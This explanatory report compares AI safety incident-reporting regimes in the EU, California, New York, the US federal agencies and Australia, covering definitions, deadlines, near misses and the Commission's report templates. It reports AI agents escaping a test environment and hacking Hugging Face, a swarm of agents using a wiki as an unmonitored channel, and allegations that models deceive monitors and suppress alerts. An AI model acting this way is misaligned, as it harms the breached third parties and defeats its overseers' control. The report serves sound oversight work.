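# Collecting AI safety incident and evaluation reports for regulators in standard data formats

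## What regulators collect, and why they want it combined

In AI safety reporting, companies that develop, test or run AI systems tell public authorities what has gone wrong with them and how the systems performed on safety tests. The practice borrows from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where authorities have long collected reports from many organisations and searched them for patterns. In AI it is new and inconsistent, and much of the difficulty is in combining reports that different companies wrote for different readers.

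Regulators collect incident reports and evaluation reports. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused, or took part in, a harmful or unauthorised event. An evaluation report is a developer's or outside tester's account of how a model performed on tests of its safety or its dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for both under one heading, "risks and harms", which covers the results of internal and external evaluations as well as descriptions of deaths, injuries, damage to infrastructure and near misses (events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so).

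Regulators can't replace evaluation reports with incident reports, or the reverse. Testers work under controlled conditions and look for failures that people have already thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that real use also causes failures no test anticipated, because users find new purposes, attackers find new tricks and models behave in unexpected ways. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, surveys how regulators and independent groups define, classify, monitor and report AI failures. Incident reports capture some of the unanticipated failures, but only after they have happened and someone has noticed them. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

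A regulator cannot tell from a single report, even a frank one, whether an incident reflects a problem at one company or a wider one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. Taken alone, that disclosure could be explained equally well by weak containment at OpenAI or by a tendency common to capable agents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, Anthropic, Meta and Google said soon afterwards that their systems had also hacked other organisations. A fault specific to OpenAI could not explain all of these incidents.

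The same weakness can also affect several products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, worked on many language models besides the one they were written for. One developer's report may therefore be a warning about several other models. Some incidents arise when different companies' systems interact. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination. Separate reports could have missed this, because each seller could truthfully have said that its software was working normally.

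### Separate regimes and a changed vocabulary

No central body receives these reports. The EU has its own rules, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out how New York, California and Illinois each impose different duties on the largest developers. At federal level, CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no system in September 2026 that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. A White House task force has since called such reporting a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relies on Anadolu Agency and Axios, mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalties. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot in which willing countries would agree on common incident categories and what to share before working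 out how to exchange it securely.

A change in American federal terminology further complicates searches across jurisdictions. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term currently has the same meaning as the old one in federal statute, and that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. "SI" in a federal paper from late 2026 therefore covers ordinary AI systems, not only the hypothetical systems far beyond human ability that researchers have usually meant by "super intelligence". State and European authorities still use the old term.

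For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both kinds of incident at once, so two authorities might file it under different names.

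### Schemas, portals and feeds

A schema is an agreed list of the fields in a report, with the permitted values of each. Suppose a company writes to an authority, "Overnight our coding assistant found a password in a settings file and used it to log in to a customer's database." Under a schema, the company would record this as *event type: unauthorised access*. A second company might call a similar event "privilege escalation", and a third might call it "credential misuse by the agent". An official who searched the letters for "password" would find only the first, but a search on the coded field would find all three. However, the code omits that the password was in a settings file, which another developer would need to know to prevent a repeat.

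Designers of reporting forms disagree about how much free text to allow. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the European Commission's template for serious incidents, which includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", with the OECD's framework, which offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Privacy is one reason to prefer categories. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. A category as narrow as "password misuse by a coding assistant at a regional bank" might contain only one report, which could identify the bank. A broad category such as "unauthorised access" might contain fifty reports, but an engineer would learn little from it.

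A portal is a secure website where a person types in a report or uploads a document. A standardised data feed regularly sends reports in one agreed format that the receiving computer can read without retyping. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs both. Its web portal accepts mandatory and voluntary reports of cyber incidents, and its Automated Indicator Sharing programme passes signs of attack from machine to machine. Authorities collect AI safety reports through templates, portals and secure uploads, and as of December 2026 none appears to use an automated feed. Reports submitted through a portal may not share a format, and if developers upload their own documents, officials have to read each one and code it by hand.

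### Three uses that pull the design apart

What a form should ask depends on how its readers will use the answers, and there is no consensus on that. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences between existing frameworks to this lack of consensus over whether a report should supply enough detail to analyze causes, only identify an incident that deserves investigation, or help analysts find patterns across many cases. A regulator has three practical uses for reports: urgent warning, oversight of one company, and statistics across companies.

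An urgent warning has to arrive while someone can still act on it, and it only needs to state which system is involved, what it did, whether it is still doing it, and whom to call. Congressman Nathaniel Moran designed his AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill of June 2026, around such warnings because he argued that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would report within seven days of discovering dangerous activity and add details later, and the Department of Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers,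 warns that deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports when they assume the causes have already been fully analyzed.

Overseeing one company requires detail instead. To find out whether the company did what it promised, the regulator needs names, logs, the history of decisions, and the company's evaluation reports to compare with what happened after release. Free text helps, and comparability with other companies hardly matters. The regulator also needs evidence that does not come from the company. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates federal AI policy, said in October 2026 that the government would not just wait for companies to vouch for their own work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force was still considering how to verify companies' claims independently.

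Statistics across companies require every reporter to put the same kind of event in the same category and to report minor events as reliably as spectacular ones. The categories also have to stay the same for years. The company's name matters less, and a long narrative mostly gets in the way. Compiling these statistics is the least developed use of the reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. One reason agreement is hard, according to Sidhu and colleagues, is that a classification by technique written before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", while constant revision would make it impossible to compare one year's figures with the next.

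Sidhu and colleagues also distinguish between conflicting definitions of an incident and differing classification systems. Conflicting definitions cause friction because a legal definition determines who must report. Several classification systems can coexist, since one may sort incidents by cause and another by harm, and a database can apply both to the same record.

Reporting in stages eases the conflict between speed and depth. Under the Commission's template, companies report little about causes at first and give the definitive root cause in the final report, so a warning can go out early while the authority continues to gather information about the company. This improves statistics only if the authority corrects its first entries, because an event that an official codes as a malfunction on the second day may turn out two months later to have been deliberate misuse.

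### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief aims to distinguish "sharing", "reporting" and "response", which people often use interchangeably. It defines incident reporting much as the laws do, as formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
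| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | Usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

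This distinction affects what a regulator can combine. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. Such sharing depends on trust, and the Forum argues that companies will tell one another less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. At a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, two days after the brief appeared, the Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Information that members share through the Forum therefore does not automatically reach a public authority.

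This problem is worst for near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, because broad duties make serious reports hard to find and vague ones lead companies to interpret the rule differently, so their reports can't be compared. The Forum's members would have to comply with a wider duty, which gives them a reason to prefer a narrow one, but their point about vague definitions still holds. Sidhu and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss. They also cite Paeth and colleagues, who argue that harms too small to notice individually can be severe in aggregate. If so, a regulator that receives only the severe cases will be late to notice such harms.

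### The case for reporting to government

Proposals for reporting to government came before the American state laws. When Kolt and colleagues, several of them then at Google DeepMind, published theirs in 2024, there was no dedicated government database for information on AI development and deployment. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, not near misses or anticipated risks. An executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify the reports' exact contents or format. The government later rescinded it. Kolt and colleagues expected reporting to raise awareness of risks, push developers towards safer practice and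 let policymakers see what they were regulating. They also thought it might be better to send cybersecurity and biosecurity reports to the agencies in those fields than to a single central office.

The fullest official case for "adverse event reporting", a term taken from medicine, is the California report of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the previous September. In it, Bommasani and colleagues claim four benefits. Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had listed in advance. Companies that saw a widespread problem in the reports might fix it before it caused a costly accident. Standardised reports would let government and industry detect the same patterns and coordinate. The cost would be modest because companies would bear it only when an incident occurred. The report builds on an earlier recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee,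 a federal advisory body, and some of the same people wrote both, so they are not independent endorsements.

The claim of modest cost seems at odds with the report's own evidence. The report lists the expense of reading and investigating submissions as an obstacle, and it cites an estimate that CISA's mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably far exceed that sum, but they base this on estimates of cyber losses, which vary widely. The other obstacles they list are the difficulty of defining a reportable event and poor compliance even with mandatory schemes, such as those for reporting reactions to vaccines.

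The promise that reporting will reveal unforeseen harms is also in tension with the advice to begin with a tightly defined set of harms. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting narrow because overly inclusive criteria have filled other reporting systems with noise, and they want agencies to review the reports regularly and widen the criteria as new risks appear. Voluntary reports from users, collected alongside developers' mandatory ones, would have to provide the first signs of harms the narrow list omits.

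One of their suggestions would damage the combined data. They propose that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory incident reports by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary of the results. This would reward testing, but it would also remove the companies that test most from the record, so a regulator could no longer check whether their models fail less often in use.

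## Which events must be reported, to whom and how fast

Regulators can combine only the reports they receive, which depend on how each law defines a reportable event. As of December 2026, the European Union and California require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain failures. A similar requirement takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. US federal agencies and the White House have asked for voluntary reports, and Australia has announced a law but has not published a draft.

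| Regime | Event | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days: critical infrastructure. 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach. 10 days: death. 15 days: other serious harm | In force |
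| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened | 2 days: critical infrastructure or widespread infringement. 10 days: death. 15 days: other cases | Not yet live; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
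| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Control incident or near miss | Specialist centres at NIST and the NSA | None | Voluntary |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Reporting system in preparation | Without delay | Demand with no legal force |
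| Australian proposal | "Incident" (no definition yet) | Australian Government | "Rapidly" | Announced on 10 November 2026 |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. Their deadlines may still differ, since New York uses California's term, "critical safety incident", but allows 72 hours for reporting where California allows 15 days. Anyone combining reports from the three states would have to compare the Illinois trigger and deadline with the others clause by clause.

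### European deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A separate document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets the deadlines in days. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it, according to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training firm that advises companies on the Act.

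The Code's reporting deadlines depend on an incident's consequences. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds). It has ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights. Allowing more time for a death than for a cybersecurity breach makes sense if the deadlines reflect how fast the harm can spread rather than how serious it is.

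The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. Suppose a water company suffers a major breakdown on 1 March, and on 20 March a developer finds logs suggesting that its agent was responsible. The developer must report by 22 March, even if its engineers have not confirmed the cause.

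Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risk. The Code sets no deadline for resolution, so a developer can delay its final report for as long as the fix takes, though it must include what it learns in the regular updates.

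Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education. These providers report to a national authority, not to the AI Office. Organisations that use the systems must also report serious incidents. According to Hennis, an employer that discovers one in its hiring software must immediately inform the provider, which is best placed to investigate, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the employer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's Article 73 duty.

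Hennis explains that the duties for the AI Act's listed high-risk uses will not apply until 2 December 2027, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. Until then, the EU will receive reports about failures of the most capable models but no equivalent reports about the products that companies build on them. Once both duties apply, a single failure could produce two reports, one from the model's developer to the AI Office and one from the product's provider to a national authority.

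### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or a public safety agency. The most urgent reports may therefore go first to an office that collects no other AI reports.

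Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, they must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing. The summaries contain the developer's judgement of what could go wrong, so a company could probably meet the duty without describing any particular failure.

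SB 53 also allows developers to report under a federal standard instead of California's. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with California's, even if the federal standard requires no report to the state. If the Office used this power, some developers' reports would go only to the federal government, and neither government would hold a complete set of reports unless the two exchanged records. No current federal document appears to qualify, because the only detailed guidance is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting to the government.

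### Federal requests and the Australian proposal

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes two layers of reporting in the agencies' October 2026 key practices. Organisations should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The National Law Review adds that these voluntary reports should concentrate on what the AI agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised computers would omit the part specific to AI. The agencies also want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through on the way to its target.

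The Frontier Model Forum would call much of this "information sharing", which includes informal briefings to an agency about a new capability or early findings from internal tests, with both sides agreeing on what is useful. A developer can share information this way before it knows whether an event meets a legal definition. But a regulator trying to combine reports cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents or chose not to mention them. The National Law Review nevertheless expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, which would give them some weight in contracts and lawsuits.

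In October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings. Their statement creates no legal duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites through Bloomberg. The meeting opened a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

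Australia plans to make incident reporting mandatory. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, a new regulator would enforce a requirement to notify the Australian Government of incidents "rapidly". The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or give a start date. A government review of an episode in which OpenAI agents infiltrated an Australian health website gives some indication of the scope. It recommended considering mandatory, time-limited reports of cyber incidents involving agents and of "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that departs from what the people responsible for a system intended. The government accepted the review's recommendations.

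### What counts as an incident

The European and Californian definitions begin with harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as Hennis summarises it, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. These are death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious harm to property or the environment". California sets a much higher bar. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

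- access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

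A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Deception is the only one of the four incident categories that does not require injury or loss.

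The federal agencies instead define a control incident by the agent's conduct. An agent causes one by breaking limits that can be "explicit or implicit", and the breach "may or may not affect an external party". An agent that transfers company money without permission causes a control incident even if the bank reverses the payment and nobody loses anything.

However, the federal definition omits harm that originates with an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as instructed if the operator or an adversary directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page, a travel company's agent obeys it and customers lose their deposits, the event is not primarily a control incident, because the agent did what someone told it to do. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind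 spot. The European definition would cover the same event if the loss were serious enough, because it is based on the outcome, whether or not an attacker was involved. The federal exclusion helps engineers separate an agent that departs from its instructions from one that follows the wrong person's, but it is poorly suited to counting the people AI systems have harmed.

The regimes diverge most on near misses. The federal agencies invite developers to share any event that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of how the United States might build such a system, goes further and counts near misses as incidents, alongside events that caused harm. The Code of Practice ties the term to serious incidents and creates no separate duty to report near misses. Developers must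 consider near misses when identifying risks, and their serious incident reports must include any patterns they can reasonably connect with the incident, such as individual or aggregate data on near misses. The AI Office thus learns of the warning signs after the harm has occurred. SB 53 has no general near-miss category, although its deception clause covers one kind of dangerous precursor.

Incidents during training and testing can be reportable, not only those after release. The Code covers serious incidents along a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, and counts the developer's own use of the model as use. The federal definition lists development, evaluation and use. California's reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the legislature evidently expected some reports to concern use inside companies. The statute does not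 define "internal use", however, so it may be unclear whether a test run counts.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test of these definitions because it happened during a hacking exercise set by OpenAI, affected an outside company, and injured no one. KQED explains that the agents had been told to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

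Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the intruding agent took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agent was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

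Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The statute supports him on most points. Two of the four categories require death or bodily injury. The catastrophic-risk category requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, and Hugging Face said the agent had accessed no customer content beyond five datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

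The deception category might apply, because the exercise was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, and so the exception for tests would not obviously cover it. An official would still have to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls, and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. If a court accepts those allegations, episodes like these could fall within SB 53 even though nobody was hurt. The suit does not depend on that reading, because it is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

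*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach. The breach fits most naturally in the Code's five-day category, which expressly includes cyberattacks. But OpenAI may not have had a duty to notify them, because a serious cybersecurity breach is not among the four outcomes in Article 3(49), and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. On a strict reading, a hack counts only if it also causes one of those outcomes, such as serious harm to property, and five exposed datasets may not meet that test. Developers in doubt have good reason to report anyway, and the AI Office has good reason to settle the question before a less cooperative company decides it need not report.

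The deadlines below assume that OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement on 21 July, the latest possible date.

| Rule | Would the breach start the clock? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Probably | 26 July |
| EU Code, first update if the incident remained unresolved | Probably | 23 August, four weeks after a report on 26 July |
| EU Article 73 | No: the duty was not live, and the agents were not a high-risk product | None |
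| California, 15 days | No, according to state officials | Otherwise 5 August |
| New York, 72 hours | The law had not started | 24 July, if New York had counted the event |
| Federal practices | The agencies published them three months later | None |

A developer might therefore have had three, five or 15 days to report the same event, or no duty to report it at all. If New York interprets "critical safety incident" as California's officials do, its shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the event would not have triggered it.

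It also matters when the deadline starts to run. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, KQED reported. If the Code's five days had run from the end of the activity on 13 July, they would have expired on 18 July, three days before OpenAI's announcement. Deadlines that run from awareness are fair, because a company cannot report what it does not know, but they put no pressure on a company to notice incidents. The Mitiga executive, who has an interest in the subject because his company sells security services, lists some long delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. If the police tip had been a reportable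 event with a 15-day limit, Anthropic could have met the deadline by reporting it on 13 October, 87 days after it happened.

Victims can shorten that delay by reporting incidents themselves. Hugging Face went public five days before OpenAI did, and it could have told an authority what had happened to its systems, though not whose agents were responsible. Members of the public can use California's form, and signatories of the Code commit to telling users and other third parties about any existing direct reporting channels. An authority that received an unexplained intrusion report on 16 July could have asked every large developer to check its test logs.

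### Whether to widen the duty

The GovAI brief makes seven recommendations for changing the American state laws and the EU rules. Two of them are that mandatory regimes should cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara's main evidence is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and voluntary announcements by AI firms, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. He concludes that future events could reveal important safety failures without triggering any duty to report them.

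The September 2026 "wiki incident" supports Hennis's argument. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis finds that only the property outcome in the European definition could arguably apply, and that a few unwanted posts on an abandoned site fall far short of serious harm. He adds that Reuters reported OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. Anyone trying to prevent the next breakout would want to know that agents had found an unmonitored way to communicate with one another, but under the current rules a regulator learns of it only if the company chooses to report it.

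The two recommendations would have had different effects in California. SB 53 already covers harm from internal use, and the Hugging Face breach fell outside it because the harm was too small, not because it happened in a test. Adding training and evaluation to the statute without changing the casualty and damage thresholds would have made no difference. A near-miss clause would have helped only if the breach counted as a near miss of a catastrophe, so officials would have had to decide whether a billion-dollar loss was a foreseeable result of an agent searching for test answers. Under the federal definition, they would not have to make that judgment, because the breach itself was a control incident.

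OpenAI has proposed fixing this more directly by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Hugging Face breach fits that description. The quoted proposal only requires monitoring, so regulators would have no reports to combine unless developers also had a duty to report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

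The main objection to widening these duties, raised by both the Frontier Model Forum and the California report, is that the recipient would get more reports than it could handle. Papernotes, a site that summarises research, gives a rough idea of the scale. Its summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes an estimate, in a passage on hospital studies, that near misses are 300 times as frequent as events that cause harm. The figure is second-hand and concerns hospitals rather than AI agents, so only its order of magnitude is useful.

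The known number of actual control incidents is much smaller. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true figure at more than 80. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI alone told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing, against 27 it had made public, but no court has yet tested this claim. Even 80 reports in four months would be 20 a month, which a small team of officials could read in full. The flood objection is therefore weak when applied to reports of actual incidents in training and testing. Most of the burden would fall on a few companies that already keep the logs.

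The objection is much stronger for near misses. At the hospital ratio, 80 incidents would come with 24,000 near misses. Nobody has settled what counts as a single near miss, either. Suppose an agent in a sealed test tries to reach the internet and a firewall refuses the connection. This could be routine, since the firewall worked, or it could be the first sign of a breakout. In the July episode, around 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each blocked attempt were a reportable near miss, a single night could produce thousands of reports, and two developers with identical safety records could file very different numbers depending on how they counted.

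Near misses are still useful to a regulator, but they probably need a different trigger and a slower schedule than incidents. The trigger could be that an agent got past at least one security barrier before another stopped it. This would exclude ordinary refusals at the firewall but include an agent that obtained a working password and never used it. These reports are less urgent because the harm has not happened, so developers could submit them in batches. The Code of Practice already lets a developer combine several similar serious incidents in one report, and it accepts aggregate data on near misses that relate to an incident. California's large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks of using their models internally. If they added a count of near misses and a short description of the worst, the state would learn far more than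 it does now and receive only a few extra documents a quarter.

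## What one incident record contains

Once a developer decides that an event is reportable, it has to describe the event in a form that officials can search and compare. The European Commission has produced two templates, one for high-risk AI systems and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The same failure could be recorded quite differently on each.

### The template for high-risk systems

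The Commission's draft for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, version 1.0.0, begins with the name of the national authority that receives the report and the reference number that the authority assigns to the incident. The person filing the report then selects a role, such as provider or deployer (the organisation using the system), gives contact details, and names any other body that already has a report of the incident and the law that required that report.

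Five fields hold dates: when the report was submitted, when the incident occurred (start and end), when it was detected, when the company became aware that it was reportable, and when the next report is expected. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring tool starts rejecting sound applications on 1 March, a clerk notices on 20 March, and the provider's lawyers conclude on 2 April that the law requires a report. With all three dates, an authority can see that the fault went unnoticed for 19 days and that the company then took another 13 to recognise it as reportable.

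The report type has five permitted values: initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, final for a reportable incident, and final for a non-reportable one. The last value lets a provider that reported a suspected incident close the case with an explanation if its investigation finds that the system was not at fault. The authority then has a record of the false alarm and the reasoning, instead of an initial report that stays open indefinitely.

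The fields describing the system are less suitable for AI. They include a serial number, a lot or batch number and a firmware version, and the awareness date refers to the "manufacturer". These terms suit a physical product such as a medical device, but a language model that a company updates on its own servers has no batch number. The "Model" field sits beside the catalogue number and evidently means the product's model name. There is no field for the general-purpose model that the product runs on.

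The provider chooses the type of harm from eight categories: death, harm to health, disruption of the management of critical infrastructure, disruption of its operation, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, harm to property, harm to the environment, and all other reportable incidents. In one text box, the provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely causality. A field next to it records the estimated number of users affected, an awkward measure for many high-risk systems. For example, the users of hiring software are recruiters, but a biased system harms the applicants.

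The provider also uses free text to analyse the cause and to describe its corrective and preventive actions. Only the questions about its risk assessment have coded answers. The provider answers yes or no on whether it has reviewed the assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. The form ends with a statement that, by submitting it, the provider does not concede that the system failed or contributed to the incident. An official who enters a cause from such a report into a database is therefore recording the provider's own view and should label it as such.

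### The template for general-purpose models

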